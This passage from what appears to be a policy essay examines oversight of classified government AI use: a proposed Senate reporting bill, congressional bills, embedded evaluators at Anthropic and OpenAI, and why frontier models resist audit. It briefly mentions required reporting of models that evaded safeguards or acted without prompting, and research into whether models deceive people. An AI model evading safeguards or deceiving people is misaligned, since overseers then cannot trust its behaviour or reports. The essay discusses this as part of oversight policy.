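The most specific proposal of the autumn came from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon:

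- who can get at a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- about incidents such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- about serious flaws or worrying behavior, within seven days of recognizing that they are serious
- about past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting

A company would also have to certify every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. A similar duty would have helped the FBI supervise SAIC. But the information would go to the Pentagon, which would not have to report anything about its own use of the models. Companies without a large defense contract would be exempt. Anthropic would probably be exempt, since the Pentagon has canceled its contracts.

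Congress can also oversee secret AI through the yearly defense and intelligence bills. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 contains many reporting requirements and restricts officials' travel until they meet set goals (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). This is a weaker version of the condition Congress put on CAPPS II, which held back the program's money rather than officials' travel. In July, the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that combined more investment in AI with new oversight powers, according to Vance (2026), *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. If Congress puts conditions on a particular secret AI program, it will probably do so in a classified annex.

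### Use inside the companies

AI companies test and use their new models before they sell them, and few outsiders know what those models can do. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Otherwise, outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. The NSA started using Mythos around the same time, according to press reports that Lin cited in her ruling. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had told its components a month earlier to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic decided whom to tell about Mythos and told the government before the public, whereas the White House had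 decided who was told about Stellar Wind.

Since then Anthropic and OpenAI have let embedded evaluators in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced its terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally.

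| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access like an employee's | Each works within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow cuts | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | | OpenAI can ask for one |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have narrower rights to publish.

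These terms give evaluators more say over publication than the Carnivore and SWIFT reviewers had. Evaluators who work inside the company can also notice things nobody thought to ask about.

Some weaknesses of the earlier reviews remain. METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for agencies that can issue orders, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. METR's main power is to publish, and Anthropic can cut some of what it writes. Narrow cuts may be harmless, but readers can judge that only if the company marks each one and gives a reason, as the Justice Department had to do with Carnivore. Delay is a bigger problem than it was in 2000, because within a few months the company may have replaced the model that a report describes.

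Embedded evaluators also have access to only part of the relevant information. METR's staff could learn how Anthropic trained Claude and how employees use it, but they could not have learned from Anthropic's records how the Pentagon used it. The Pentagon had the prompts and results but did not need to know much about the training. If OpenAI's models run on classified networks the way Claude Gov did, its assessors face the same limit.

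### How frontier AI differs from the earlier programs

*The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, compares the problem to one closed box inside another. National security agencies work in secret, so the public and most of Congress cannot see what they do. Many AI systems are also opaque to their users, so even an official with every clearance may be unable to find out why a model gave a certain answer.

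Overseers of the older systems could usually find faults once they had access to one secret item. Reviewers found Carnivore's faults once they had its source code, and other lawyers found the faults in Yoo's opinions once they could read them. Nobody can read a language model that way, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers that no person wrote. Reviewers have to test it, as the Pentagon does, and tests cover only the situations that the testers think of.

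General-purpose models also undermine oversight tools that depend on describing a system in advance, such as DHS's privacy form and the conditions on CAPPS II. An analyst with a chatbot on a classified network might use it to translate a phone call, shorten a budget memo, and then identify suspicious travelers in a file of travel records. The last task is a pattern-based search, the kind that agencies must report to Congress under the 2007 act. But nobody built or bought a system for it, and an agency that listed the chatbot as an office assistant could easily leave the search out of its report.

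Frontier models change faster than auditors can review them. GAO reviewed CAPPS II and its successor for five years, while the Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its classified work in about six months. But a model on a classified network stays the same until somebody replaces it, so testers can examine each replacement before anybody relies on it, if the testing office has enough staff.

Vendors that set rules for their customers are newer still. SAIC and Lockheed Martin built what agencies asked for. The nearest precedents are Qwest, which reportedly refused to give the NSA call records, and the airlines that withdrew from CAPPS II. Deeks counts technology companies among the less traditional checks on secret government uses of AI. The Anthropic dispute gives that idea mixed support. The company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms started a public debate about surveillance and autonomous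 weapons that Congress had not held. But Anthropic could not see whether users kept to its limits, its rivals accepted the terms, and it lost the work within months.

There is also a fair objection to relying on vendors at all, since voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, who could change the company's limits whenever they liked or use them to win customers. The majority in the appeals court wrote that balancing such risks belongs to the president and the secretary. That is a good argument against a company's veto, but a weaker one against contract terms that the Pentagon knowingly accepts, as it had done with Anthropic until the autumn of 2025.

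Anyone can test ChatGPT or Claude, whereas nobody outside the government could try ThinThread. If researchers find that a public model invents sources or misreads dates, the finding probably applies to the classified version too. But Claude Gov had different safeguards from the public Claude, and the CDC's trouble came from using the wrong version. University researchers also cannot reproduce the data that Maven feeds to a model, so public tests would not reveal that a target file was out of date.

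The model is also only one part of such a system. The software around it controls which reports the model receives, what each user can ask, and whether answers are recorded. This software is ordinary code, and an auditor with access could check it much as reviewers checked Carnivore's.
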